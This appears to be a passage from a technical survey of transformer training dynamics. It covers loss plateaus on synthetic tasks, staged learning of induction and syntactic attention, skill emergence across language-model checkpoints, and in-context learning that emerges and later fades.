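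Şahin and colleagues' training experiment weakens the idea that the abrupt transition is a necessary step. The model that had little pressure to copy still developed function-vector heads, and it learned to do few-shot tasks at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. But it also had some weak induction heads, so the experiment does not rule out that a small amount of induction is enough to start the process.

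## Loss plateaus in transformers trained on structured tasks

Researchers could match the bump in the loss to induction heads only after a long investigation, because ordinary text offers no way to calculate the loss of a model that knows some things about language and not others. Artificial tasks do. The lowest loss a model can reach using only part of the available information is the uncertainty that this part leaves about the answer. If it narrows the answer down to K equally likely candidates, the best strategy is to give each a probability of 1/K, and the loss is

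−ln(1/K) = ln K

A model that assigns equal probability to K = 4 candidates, one of which is correct, has a cross-entropy loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. A plateau at that height suggests that the model has found the four candidates but cannot yet tell which is correct.

Two different strategies can have the same loss, so a plateau's height alone is not enough to show which one the model is using. A stronger test uses the KL divergence to compare the model's probabilities with those of each partial solution. The KL divergence is the extra loss from using one set of probabilities when the other is correct, and it is zero only when the two agree.

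### Ignoring the deciding clue

In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) built a very simple task of this kind. A four-layer transformer reads a six-character string and a two-character clue, then produces a four-character answer. Each string has K possible answers, and the clue determines which is correct. A model that doesn't use the clue can't get its loss below ln K.

For K between 3 and 36, the loss fell to ln K within a few hundred steps, usually stayed there for a thousand steps or more, and then dropped to almost zero. The plateau's height averaged 1.01 times the predicted value.

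The plateau's length depended on the number of training examples and apparently not on K. With 10,000 examples, the loss dropped after about 1,600 steps whether each string had 5, 10, 20 or 36 answers. With 20,000 examples, it dropped after about 3,950 steps. Between 3,000 and 36,000 examples, the plateau grew from 450 to 8,750 steps, roughly as the 1.19 power of the number of examples. Much of this growth is expected, since each step processes 128 examples and a larger dataset takes more steps to go through. But the number of passes through the data also rose, from about 19 to 31, and Sahasrabudhe has no explanation for that.

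The network began to use the clue before the loss fell. Sahasrabudhe found that shuffling the clues among the examples made no difference to the loss at first, but raised it from about halfway through the wait. At that point the network did not yet answer reliably for any of 200 sampled strings. By one and a half times the wait, it got at least 80% of the answers right for 99% of the strings when K was 10, and for 87% when K was 20. It therefore seems to learn one general way of using the clue rather than learning the strings one at a time.

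The evidence about where this happens inside the network is weaker. During the drop, removing the most important attention head raised the loss by 1.72 nats for K = 20, against 1.07 for the next head. For K = 10, the increases were 1.41 and 1.30, so the top head barely stood out. Before the drop, removing any head made almost no difference.

The plateau is a saddle with a very shallow downward direction. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the plateau from 2,100 to 7,550 steps, and at 0.005 the network never escaped. In Saad and Solla's student–teacher model, by contrast, a higher rate shortened the plateau. Sahasrabudhe attributes the lengthening to noisy updates that keep disturbing the slow movement along the shallow direction, but a higher rate also makes each step larger, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

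Most of these results come from one run per setting, all with the same random seed. Where Sahasrabudhe ran three seeds, the standard deviation of the waiting time was 22 to 71% of its mean. In different runs with 20 candidates, the loss dropped after about 3,200, 3,950 and 8,700 steps. The height of the plateau and its growth with the amount of data appeared across many settings, so they are much better supported than the exact exponent.

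A partial solution does not always produce a plateau. In another test, the network needed two clues, one to choose among five groups of answers and one to choose among the four answers in a group. The loss fell from ln 20, about 3.0 nats, to nearly zero without pausing at the level a network using only one clue would reach.

Not every plateau ends with the model learning the task. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) describes small transformers trained to plan a route through a graph. They first learned to name any neighbour of the starting point, which is right 1/k of the time when there are k branches. In some settings accuracy then jumped to nearly 100%. In others the training loss kept falling while the loss on new graphs rose, because the network was memorizing its training graphs.

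### Counting symbols, then pairs

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) generated each training sequence from a new chain with random transition probabilities, so a model had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

Suppose the sequence so far is A B A B A B A. A model that counts single symbols finds four A's and three B's, and gives A a slightly higher probability. A model that counts pairs finds that B followed every earlier A. With k possible symbols, its best estimate for a pair that has occurred c times, out of n occasions on which something followed the current symbol, is

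(c + 1) / (n + k)

For B this is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.8.

Two-layer transformers first gave every symbol the same probability. Their predictions then came to resemble those from single-symbol counts, and the loss stayed near that strategy's value for a long time before they switched quickly to pair counts. To use pair counts, they relied on a version of the induction head that takes all earlier occurrences of the current symbol into account. One-layer transformers never switched to pair counts. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, transformers with three heads per layer went through four stages: uniform guesses, then counts of single symbols, pairs and triples.

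In the staircase functions of Abbe and colleagues, learning an easy first step helps a network learn the harder ones. Here, learning to count single symbols seems to delay learning to count pairs. When Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains for which single-symbol counts were no better than uniform guessing, the transformers learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original chains.

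A simplified model suggests why. The first update moves the second layer, which matches symbols, in the right direction, but it mostly strengthens the first layer's attention to the current position instead of the previous one. While the second layer has barely changed, this amounts to counting single symbols. Attention to the previous position becomes strongest only after the second update. The model also predicts that the first layer will for a while favour positions three or five back, which is useless for the task. Edelman and colleagues saw this pattern in the full transformers shortly before the loss dropped, which is good evidence that the simplified model captures part of how transformers learn the task.

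*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) gives a mathematical reason for the plateaus. In a simplified transformer, the gradient is almost zero at weights that make the model count patterns shorter than the task requires, and it approaches zero as the sequences get longer and the weights get larger. This explains why training would slow down near such a solution, but not why it would reach one.

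### Attention patterns in order of importance

Pair counting needs two layers to work together, but stages can also appear in a single layer. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) uses a task in which the next symbol depends on the previous 12, divided into three groups of four. More recent groups have more influence.

At step 60, all three attention heads attended mainly to the most influential group, rather than taking one group each. By step 300 one had moved to the next group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own. The transformer's predictions were closest first to those of a predictor using only the most influential group, then to one using two groups, and finally to one using all three. Zhang and colleagues found that heads in linear attention become active one at a time, whereas here the heads first compete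 for the same pattern. When one moves away, the others adjust their output to cancel the errors it makes during the move.

Yüksel and colleagues also tested what the stages depend on. When the heads started out identical, the network learned only one pattern, because nothing could make the heads differ. When the three groups were equally important, it learned one pattern and then the other two together, in two stages instead of three.

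Smaller datasets also reduced the number of stages. With 600 training sequences, the heads concentrated on the two most influential groups and gave little weight to the third. Stopping training at the best validation loss can therefore leave a network with a simpler solution than the true one, and how much simpler depends on the amount of data.

The researchers proved parts of this account for a regression version of the task. If the heads start out identical, they all converge on the strongest pattern. A head that then breaks away learns the next strongest if it starts with a slight bias toward that pattern.

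### Levels of a hidden tree

Sentences also have a nested structure that a list of past positions doesn't capture. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, generated sentences from a random grammar. A hidden symbol expands into two or three others, each of these expands in the same way, and a third expansion produces 8 to 27 tokens. Each level has eight possible symbols. The transformer receives only the tokens and must predict the last one.

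The task is difficult because the grouping varies. The last three tokens may come from one three-way expansion, or the last two may form a pair that follows an unrelated token. In the grammar Parley used, each reading allows about two of the eight tokens in the final position. A model that cannot tell the readings apart has up to four candidates, and its loss is about 1.21 nats after correcting for tokens that both readings allow. A model that recognizes a three-way expansion has two candidates and a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

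The table gives the stages for test sentences in which every expansion is three-way. The losses follow from Parley's formulas.

| Checkpoint | What the transformer uses | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,024 | The last three tokens, with both readings mixed | 1.21 |
| Step 16,384 | The last three tokens, with the right reading | 0.69 |
| Step 262,144 | Two levels of grammar rules | 0.35 |
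| Step 2,097,152 | All three levels | 0.26 |

The first three checkpoints fall in the first eighth of the run, so the stages look evenly spaced only on a logarithmic time axis.

Parley also checked the stages against the network's internal activity. Simple readouts could recover the hidden symbol above the second-to-last group of three tokens by step 16,384, and the symbol above the preceding group by step 262,144. They could recover the symbol covering the first nine tokens only at the last stage. These results show that the information is present in the network, but not that the prediction depends on it.

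The final stage also needed a deeper network when the trees varied between training sentences. Six-layer networks reached the lowest loss, but three-layer networks had not after about ten million steps. Three layers were enough when every sentence had the same tree. In the six-layer networks, the first half of the layers computed the hidden symbols and the second half gradually improved the prediction.

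### Inside a stalled transformer

Matching a plateau to a partial solution shows what a transformer can do, but not what it does on the tokens it gets wrong. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu studied this in a one-layer transformer that reads 16 numbers and must output the first number, then the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17.

During the plateau, the model got the first output right, since this only requires copying, but mostly repeated itself for the rest. Within about 50 steps, the share of outputs equal to the next one rose to about 0.8. The internal vectors for different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means they point in exactly the same direction). These vectors were distinct before the attention layer but not after it. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely moved, but repetition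 fell and attention shifted towards the right positions.

The researchers then intervened on the attention:

- Multiplying the attention to the right positions by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, and the similarity peaked at about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau much longer.
- Starting with the attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) of a finished network removed the plateau almost entirely.
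- Starting with the finished MLP, or with the finished embeddings alone, did not help.

In this task, the slow part is learning which positions to attend to. Singh and colleagues found something similar for induction heads, where supplying parts of the attention circuit could turn a plateau into a smooth curve. The time needed to find the right positions may also explain a result of Baherwani and colleagues on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by a fixed rule. The plateau's length depended on state size and sequence length, but mostly not on the task's other settings. As sequences got longer, the plateau first shortened, because the model had more information, and then lengthened.

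Early in training, the transformer used only a few distinct tokens even on a task whose correct outputs never contained the same token twice in a row, so the repetition doesn't simply reflect a pattern in the data. When the correct output was one token repeated throughout, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Gopalani and Hu conclude that repetitive outputs are easier to learn, but it is not yet known why they are easier or why attention learns slowly.

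### How close these tasks come to text

Language models go through a similar state at the beginning of training. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between the vectors for successive output tokens rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps, and many outputs consisted of one repeated token. In OLMo-2, another openly released model, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. These measurements show that the degenerate state occurs outside artificial tasks, but they do not show that a sudden drop in the loss ends it.

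Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trained a transformer on sentences from a fixed binary tree, and its loss on the last token fell through a series of plateaus as it learned successive levels. Each time the network learned another level, the similarity between its activity at different positions extended over longer distances. They found the same kind of long-range similarity, growing from layer to layer, in Gemma 2 9B, a language model trained on ordinary text. This supports the idea that deeper layers represent features that stay relevant over longer stretches of text. But Gemma was already fully trained, so the comparison doesn't show that it learned these features in stages.

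Other features of the tasks are less realistic. The rules in Parley's grammar are random and equally likely to be used, and the transformer trains only on the last token of each sentence. Yüksel and colleagues note that their task leaves out the richer abstractions of language. Sahasrabudhe describes the link between the clue task and language models as an analogy. Each task also has only a few things to learn, so its plateaus do not average out as they can in a language model. Edelman and colleagues think that simple but incomplete solutions may be common in language modelling too. It is still unknown whether these simple solutions speed up or delay the better ones there.

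## Skills that appear suddenly between checkpoints of language models

In the Markov chain task, learning to count single symbols delayed learning to count pairs. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and colleagues found a similar competition between strategies in BERT, a masked language model they trained on ordinary English. BERT reads text with 15% of its tokens hidden and predicts the hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Its loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, and its grammatical ability improved sharply during the second part of that fall.

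### Attention that follows grammar

Linguists describe a sentence as a tree in which each word depends on another, its parent. In "builds ugly nests", "ugly" depends on "nests", which depends on "builds". Some attention heads in trained BERT models each specialize in one such relation. One head links nouns to their adjectives, for example, and another links verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues call this specialization syntactic attention structure.

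To measure it, they derived a syntax tree from the attention weights. For each attention head, they took a word's predicted parent to be the word that shared the most attention with it. For each type of relation, they used the head whose predictions were most accurate. The score was the share of parents predicted correctly in newspaper text that linguists had analysed.

They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model scores a point if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would average 50%.

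They dated each jump by finding the step t at which the slope of a score f increases most, that is, where

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest for a fixed interval Δ. This rule picks out a step on any curve, even a smooth one, so the evidence for a jump has to come from the curves themselves. In three runs with different starting weights, the attention score spiked and levelled off while the loss kept falling. The BLiMP score broke upward shortly afterwards. Between the two jumps, the complexity of the network's internal representations rose, although it declined for most of the rest of training.

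BLiMP accuracy scores each sentence pair as right or wrong, which can exaggerate a jump. The researchers therefore also plotted p/(p + p̄), where p and p̄ are the probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the jump remained. This check is limited, though, because the ratio equals 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the difference between the two log-probabilities. This S-shaped function can make a steady rise in m look abrupt. The drop in the loss does not have this problem.

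### Suppressing the structure during training

The order of the two jumps suggests that the attention structure makes the grammatical ability possible, but it doesn't prove it. Among 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, those with higher attention scores had neither lower loss nor better grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training by adding a term to the loss:

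L = L_masked + λ · Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the largest attention weight any head places between them. A positive λ penalizes the structure and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. The researchers trained each model briefly on these tasks before testing it.

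| Treatment of the attention structure | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With a permanent penalty, neither jump clearly appeared. But the model still scored 67% on BLiMP, well above chance, so the structure is necessary for only part of the model's grammatical ability. Rewarding the structure lowered the loss early in training, but left the model with a much higher loss and no better grammar.

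The penalized model also had an abrupt transition, at about step 6,000, when it seems to have learned to use words from a longer stretch of text regardless of grammatical links. Its predictions from long contexts improved at that point, and its attention depended less on how far away a word was. This strategy competes with the grammatical one. When the researchers lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, the attention structure formed sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. Keeping the penalty longer weakened the later spike and eventually prevented it.

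Lifting the penalty in the middle of the early transition, rather than before or well after it, produced the worst models on every measure. A network may therefore be unusually sensitive to changes in its training during a transition. The benefit of a brief penalty is less certain. It lowered the loss by only 0.02, and the advantage was no longer significant in longer runs. The researchers had also chosen 3,000 steps because that setting gave the lowest test loss at the same checkpoint.

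A penalty on attention can also affect things other than its target. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause might be some structure closely tied to the one they measured. Their best evidence for a causal link is that the jump in grammar always followed the jump in attention, even when the intervention changed the timing of the attention jump.

### A rise in errors before the improvement

BERT's accuracy on some BLiMP sets fell when the attention structure formed, then recovered. Hong and Hong report a more general worsening in a character-level model trained on Shakespeare. They generated text at each checkpoint and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text. The number of different wrong words stayed flat for about 200 steps, peaked near step 250 and then fell sharply. Over the same period, the average length of the correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters.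 All five runs showed this pattern.

Hong and Hong interpret the temporary rise in errors as evidence of a first-order phase transition, in which a system has to pass through worse states to reach a better one. They borrow the idea from a theory of grokking in two-layer networks. A simpler explanation is that a model that begins to write longer strings can make many more different mistakes, even if a smaller share of its words is wrong, because 26 letters make 676 two-letter strings and 17,576 three-letter strings.

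The researchers trained only one size of model, so they could not check whether the change gets sharper as the model grows. They leave that test, and classifying the transition, to future work. Their data support the claim that the model reorganizes at around step 250, but the claim that this transition is first-order rests on an analogy with physical phase transitions.

### Grammar in models that predict the next word

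Most current language models, unlike BERT, predict only the next token. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained small models of this kind on web text for 2,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. Of the 67 BLiMP sets, the models had largely learned 19 by step 300 and never reached 80% accuracy on another 27. The researchers could follow the rise in accuracy on the remaining 21.

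They then divided the pairs in a set according to whether the deciding phrase, such as "this sketch", had appeared word for word in the training text. In five of the six sets that met all their criteria, the models reached 80% on the pairs with familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the rest. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce the delay. But familiar phrases probably contain more common words, which random splits do not control for.

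The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so it did not show which grammatical rules the model was learning. In most sets, the difference in log-probability between the two sentences rose over the same steps as the accuracy. The improvement was therefore not just a product of the scoring, although the difference may have risen gradually over those steps.

How sudden such a rise looks also depends on what it is compared with. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) covers 705 checkpoints from models of five sizes, each trained with three seeds. On most grammatical phenomena, accuracy barely changed over the first 100 million tokens, then rose steeply and began to level off at about 1 billion. The rise took about nine times as long as the flat period before it, and 30% of the whole run of 3 billion tokens. The average curve is not abrupt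 if an abrupt change must be short compared with the training before it, though averaging 15 models may have blurred sharper rises in single runs.

### A survey of 91 skills

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested 91 skills on public checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, drawn from four families including Pythia and OLMo. The skills ranged from copying a word to translating one and then reversing its letters. The researchers dated each skill to the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeded a fixed threshold, such as 80%.

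Skills crossed the threshold in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. This agreement dropped substantially when the threshold was a fraction of each model's best score. A weak model can reach half of its best score early without being able to do the task, so the choice of threshold partly determines what counts as acquiring a skill.

A composite skill chains two simpler ones. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite skill appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it appeared before one part, and in three it appeared before both. A model that can perform a composite skill should be able to perform each part, so these exceptions suggest that some tests underestimate what a model can do.

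The survey measures the order in which skills appear, and Liu and colleagues state that they were not concerned with how suddenly they do so. Their tests would also be a poor way to measure suddenness, because only exactly correct answers count and the checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart. The induction-head transition that Olsson and colleagues observed took place between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so it would fit between two neighbouring checkpoints.

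### How much is learned abruptly

The loss on single tokens shows changes in more detail than a test of a whole skill. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed 1 million tokens through five training runs and found that the loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, at similar times in different runs.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, asked whether such steps could add up to the smooth loss curve of a whole model. They fitted the loss on each token with a sigmoid:

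ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ / (1 + e^(λ(t − τ)))

Here Δ is the size of the drop, τ is its midpoint and λ is its steepness. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the drops had similar shapes once the researchers lined up their midpoints. Many tokens had early midpoints, and progressively fewer had later ones. When the researchers replaced every token's curve with one average drop, shifted to that token's midpoint, they still reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell. The total loss therefore falls smoothly because of how the midpoints are spread over training.

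They also used the midpoints to weight training texts. Starting at step 2,000, they gave more weight to texts with many tokens that a reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and the loss on unseen text fell 11% faster. But a wide sigmoid can fit a gradual change, so a good fit alone does not show that the model learned a token abruptly.

Published figures on shares of tokens mostly show whether the loss rose or fell, not how suddenly it changed. *Rho-1* (2024) sorted about 320,000 validation tokens by how their loss changed during training. The loss fell clearly for 26% of them, stayed low for 51%, rose for 12% and stayed high for the remaining 11% or so. At most 26% of the tokens could therefore have been learned abruptly during this training, and some of those may have improved gradually.

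A crosscoder is a network that describes the internal activity or weights of several checkpoints with one shared list of features, so researchers can follow each feature's strength through training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares checkpoints of a Pythia model after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Detectors for particular words faded as detectors for grammatical patterns appeared, but three checkpoints are too few to show how quickly this happened.

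*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses more checkpoints and follows features in the weights that turn a model's internal activity into next-token predictions. In Pythia models, at most 2% of the features peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, when these weights reorganize. Most of the change in that window came from early features fading. Sharp peaks in the middle of training were generally rare, though a feature can also appear abruptly and then stay.

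### What public checkpoints miss

The same work shows how much the choice of checkpoints can matter. In one Pythia model, 24.1% of the features were strong early and then decayed. When the researchers fitted a new crosscoder to only the same model's checkpoints from step 256 onward, the figure was 0.02%.

Many public model suites have few or no early checkpoints. According to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), the first one available for OLMo-2 7B comes after 1 billion tokens, out of about 4 trillion. The small models of Muckatira and colleagues learned their grammatical rules within 200 million tokens. Large models process more tokens per step, so token counts are an imperfect way to compare their progress with that of small models, but OLMo-2 may well have gone through similar changes before its first public checkpoint.

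Pythia's early checkpoints are much closer together, which makes it easier to tell when early changes happen. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) used 19 checkpoints of Pythia-12B to study phrases such as "let alone". The model's accuracy on the grammar of these phrases peaked much earlier in training than its accuracy on their meaning. The Ettin models lacked such early checkpoints, and their learning curves were noisier and less consistent.

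Repeated runs are also scarce. Pythia has runs with ten random initializations only for models of up to 410 million parameters, and the larger sizes mostly have one run each. All sizes in the main suite were trained on the same data in the same order, so a change that appears at the same step in several of them might be due to the data just before it. Of the 25 BERT models that differ only in their seeds, five have intermediate checkpoints, and these are too far apart to show when the attention score spiked.

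Finally, the test itself can make a steady change look like a jump. Suppose a model initially favours the ungrammatical sentence in a set of pairs by an average of 0.5 nats, and this preference shifts at a constant rate until the model favours the grammatical sentence by 0.5 nats. If the standard deviation across pairs is 0.1 nats, accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% during about a quarter of the shift. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy far below the chance level of 50% on some BLiMP sets for a model with 124 million parameters. In such cases, the underlying preference can change steadily for a long time before the score moves.

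## Abilities that appear and then fade

Most of the abilities in the previous sections stayed once a network had learned them. But a transformer can acquire an ability, rely on it for a long stretch of training and then lose it while the training loss keeps falling. The best-studied example is in-context learning, which here means solving a task from examples in the input.

### In-context learning that peaks and decays

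Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each input had eight labeled images followed by a query image, whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight showed the same character as the query, and every character kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore answer by copying the label of a matching image in the input (in-context learning) or by memorizing which label belongs to which character (in-weights learning).

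Both strategies give the right answer on the training data, so the researchers needed tests that distinguish between them. To test in-context learning, they replaced the labels in each input with 0 and 1 at random, which makes memorized labels useless. To test in-weights learning, they left the query's character out of the examples, so that only a memorized label could help.

In a 12-layer transformer trained on 1,600 characters, accuracy on the in-context test rose, peaked and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly. The training loss fell throughout. Chan and colleagues had used the same settings in 2022 and saw no decline, but they stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

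Deeper networks did not keep in-context learning longer. When the researchers replaced the images with token vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models, the ability did not always emerge, but whenever it did, it later faded. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports the same rise and slow decay in a simpler classification task.

The makeup of the training data mostly affected how long the ability lasted. With 256,000 images, 12,800 characters with 20 images each gave a higher peak and a slower decline than 1,600 characters with 160 images each, perhaps because the network saw each character less often and memorized it more slowly. Making some characters much more common than others also helped, unless the imbalance was too large. When the frequency of the character with rank r was proportional to 1/r, the peak came much later and the decline was gentle. With 1/r², the most common character made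 up about 61% of the data, and in-context learning never emerged. Natural language has many distinct words with roughly 1/r frequencies, which may be why nobody had documented this kind of fading in large language models.

Penalizing large weights worked best against the fading. With a moderate L2 penalty, which adds a small multiple of the squared weights to the loss, in-context learning did not decline within the training times tested, although the network then learned little or nothing in its weights. With a stronger penalty, the fading returned. Penalizing only the attention layers did not prevent it, but penalizing only the MLP layers or the image encoder reduced it, which suggests that the memorized labels are stored mainly in those parts.

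Singh and colleagues describe this fading as the opposite of grokking, in which the more general solution appears last. In both cases the general solution seems to need smaller weights, so a penalty on large weights favours it.

### A hybrid that competes and cooperates

To find out what replaces in-context learning, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced the fading in a network with only two attention layers and no MLPs (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025). Each input had two labelled images and a query. Suppose character X always has label 24 in training, character Y always has label 25, and the query is X. The table shows the answers that three strategies would produce.

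| Input | Labels before the query | Context only | Weights only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 24, Y 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| In-context test | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | 24 | Guess |
| In-weights test | Y 25, Z 26 | Guess | 24 | Guess |
| Hybrid test | Y 24, Z 26 | Guess | 24 | 24 |
| Flipped test | X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

The network ended up using the hybrid strategy, which uses the weights to decide which label in the input belongs to the query and then copies it. This strategy cannot produce a label that is absent from the input. On the hybrid test, where the network had to choose between the two labels present, it was right 98.7% of the time. On the in-weights test it reached only 0.08% even in a much longer run, compared with 0.008% for guessing. Both strategies were present between about 3 and 20 million training sequences, and over that period the network shifted from answering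 the flipped test with the label in the context to answering with the one from training.

The hybrid reuses part of the induction circuit. When it took over, the second layer, which finds the right label and copies it, hardly changed. The first-layer heads, which had attended from each label to the preceding image, began attending from each label to itself. To confirm this, the researchers put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints. Every checkpoint after the initial plateau behaved almost as it had with its own second layer. When they froze the first layer at a given checkpoint, the network kept the strategy it had at that point.

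The two strategies therefore compete for the first layer and share the second. The sharing also helps explain why in-context learning emerges at all. When the researchers shuffled the labels from one input to the next, so that only in-context learning could work, the network got stuck on a plateau. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that was using the hybrid strategy at the end of its training.

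That second layer might have kept traces of an earlier period of in-context learning, so the researchers also trained a network on data that only the hybrid could solve and reused its second layer. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences enabled in-context learning, but earlier and later ones did not. Switching to the ordinary data after the hybrid had fully formed did not bring out in-context learning either. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of competition and cooperation "coopetition", a term from game theory.

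The hybrid can form without in-context learning. When the researchers stopped the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid still formed at about the usual time.

They summarized the account in a model with four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, whose correct values are a\*, b\*, c\* and d\*:

L = (‖a\*b\*c\* − abc‖² + μ) · ‖d\*b\*c\* − dbc‖² + α‖ad‖²

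The first bracket is the loss of in-context learning, which needs a, b and c. The next factor is the loss of the hybrid, which needs d, b and c. The shared lists b and c represent the second layer, and the last term penalizes having both a and d. The hybrid develops more slowly because d is longer than a. When μ is above zero, only the hybrid can bring the loss to zero, so in-context learning appears first and then fades. When μ = 0, either solution can bring the loss to zero, so in-context learning, which develops faster, stays.

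According to the model, in-context learning should last if it is made as accurate as the hybrid. In the original task, the matching image is usually a different drawing of the query's character, so the match is imperfect. The researchers made the two images identical and left everything else unchanged. In-context learning then emerged and persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network like the one from 2023, although a finite run cannot show that it would last forever.

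### From a general solution to a specialized one

Fading also occurs in a regression problem where both competing solutions have exact formulas. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of up to 16 example pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of eight random numbers, and y = t·x plus noise. The task is the list of coefficients t, which stays the same within a sequence and which the network has to infer from the pairs. In training, t always comes from a fixed set of M tasks.

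The general solution is ridge regression, a standard method that estimates t from the examples and works for any task. The specialized solution compares the examples with each of the M training tasks and averages those tasks with weights

w_m ∝ exp(−Σ(y − t_m·x)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. If M is 16, a few examples are usually enough to tell which task is in use, whereas ridge regression needs about eight to pin down eight coefficients. The specialized solution is therefore more accurate on the training tasks, but it fails on new ones.

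| Number of training tasks | Course of training |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Straight to the specialized solution |
| 6 to 8 | Some movement towards the general one, then specialized |
| 16 to 128 | General solution first, then specialized |
| 182 to 256 | Ends between the two |
| 362 or more | General solution, which stays |

With 16 training tasks, the loss on new tasks was lowest at about step 2,600 of 150,000, and with 128 it was lowest at about step 14,700. In both cases the loss then rose, although the network was still improving on its training tasks.

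Carroll and colleagues explain the change as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity that shifts during training. They borrow a result from Bayesian statistics, in which the solution with the lowest value of

F = nℓ + λ ln n

is the most probable after n examples. Here ℓ is the solution's average loss. The local learning coefficient λ measures its complexity, and it is lower when more directions around the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. The first term grows faster than the second, so complexity matters most early on and accuracy matters most later.

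Suppose, with invented numbers, that the specialized solution's loss is 0.01 lower than the general solution's and its λ is 20 higher. The specialized solution overtakes the general one at about n = 20,000 examples, where 0.01 · n equals 20 · ln n. If its loss is only 0.005 lower, the switch comes at about 43,000. Training on more tasks shrinks the loss advantage and should make the specialized solution more complex, because it has to store more tasks, so the switch should come later.

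Measurements partly support this. The gap in loss shrank as M grew, and the estimated complexity of the specialized networks rose past that of the general ones at about the number of tasks where the temporary general solution began to appear. But the estimates stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which the theory does not predict. The formula also implies that the specialized solution always replaces the general one eventually, yet networks with 362 or more tasks kept the general solution throughout training. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether those networks were too small, had trained for too short a time, or do not follow the Bayesian rule.

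### How the two explanations compare

In both accounts, the early solution fades because it is less accurate on the training data. Carroll and colleagues attribute its early appearance to its simplicity, while the 2025 study of coopetition attributes it to how quickly the solution is learned and to the parts it shares with its successor. The experiment with identical images is consistent with both accounts, since a simpler solution with the same loss would also persist under the trade-off.

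The experiment with shuffled labels is more informative, because removing the hybrid as an option made in-context learning slower to emerge, which the trade-off gives no reason to expect. But coopetition does not specify how the timing should depend on the number of tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) models a transformer's output as a weighted average of a general and a specialized predictor, with weights that depend on the loss and complexity of each. With three fitted parameters, this model closely matched the networks' outputs throughout training in three kinds of task, including classification with items and labels. It also predicted that the time until the general solution fades grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

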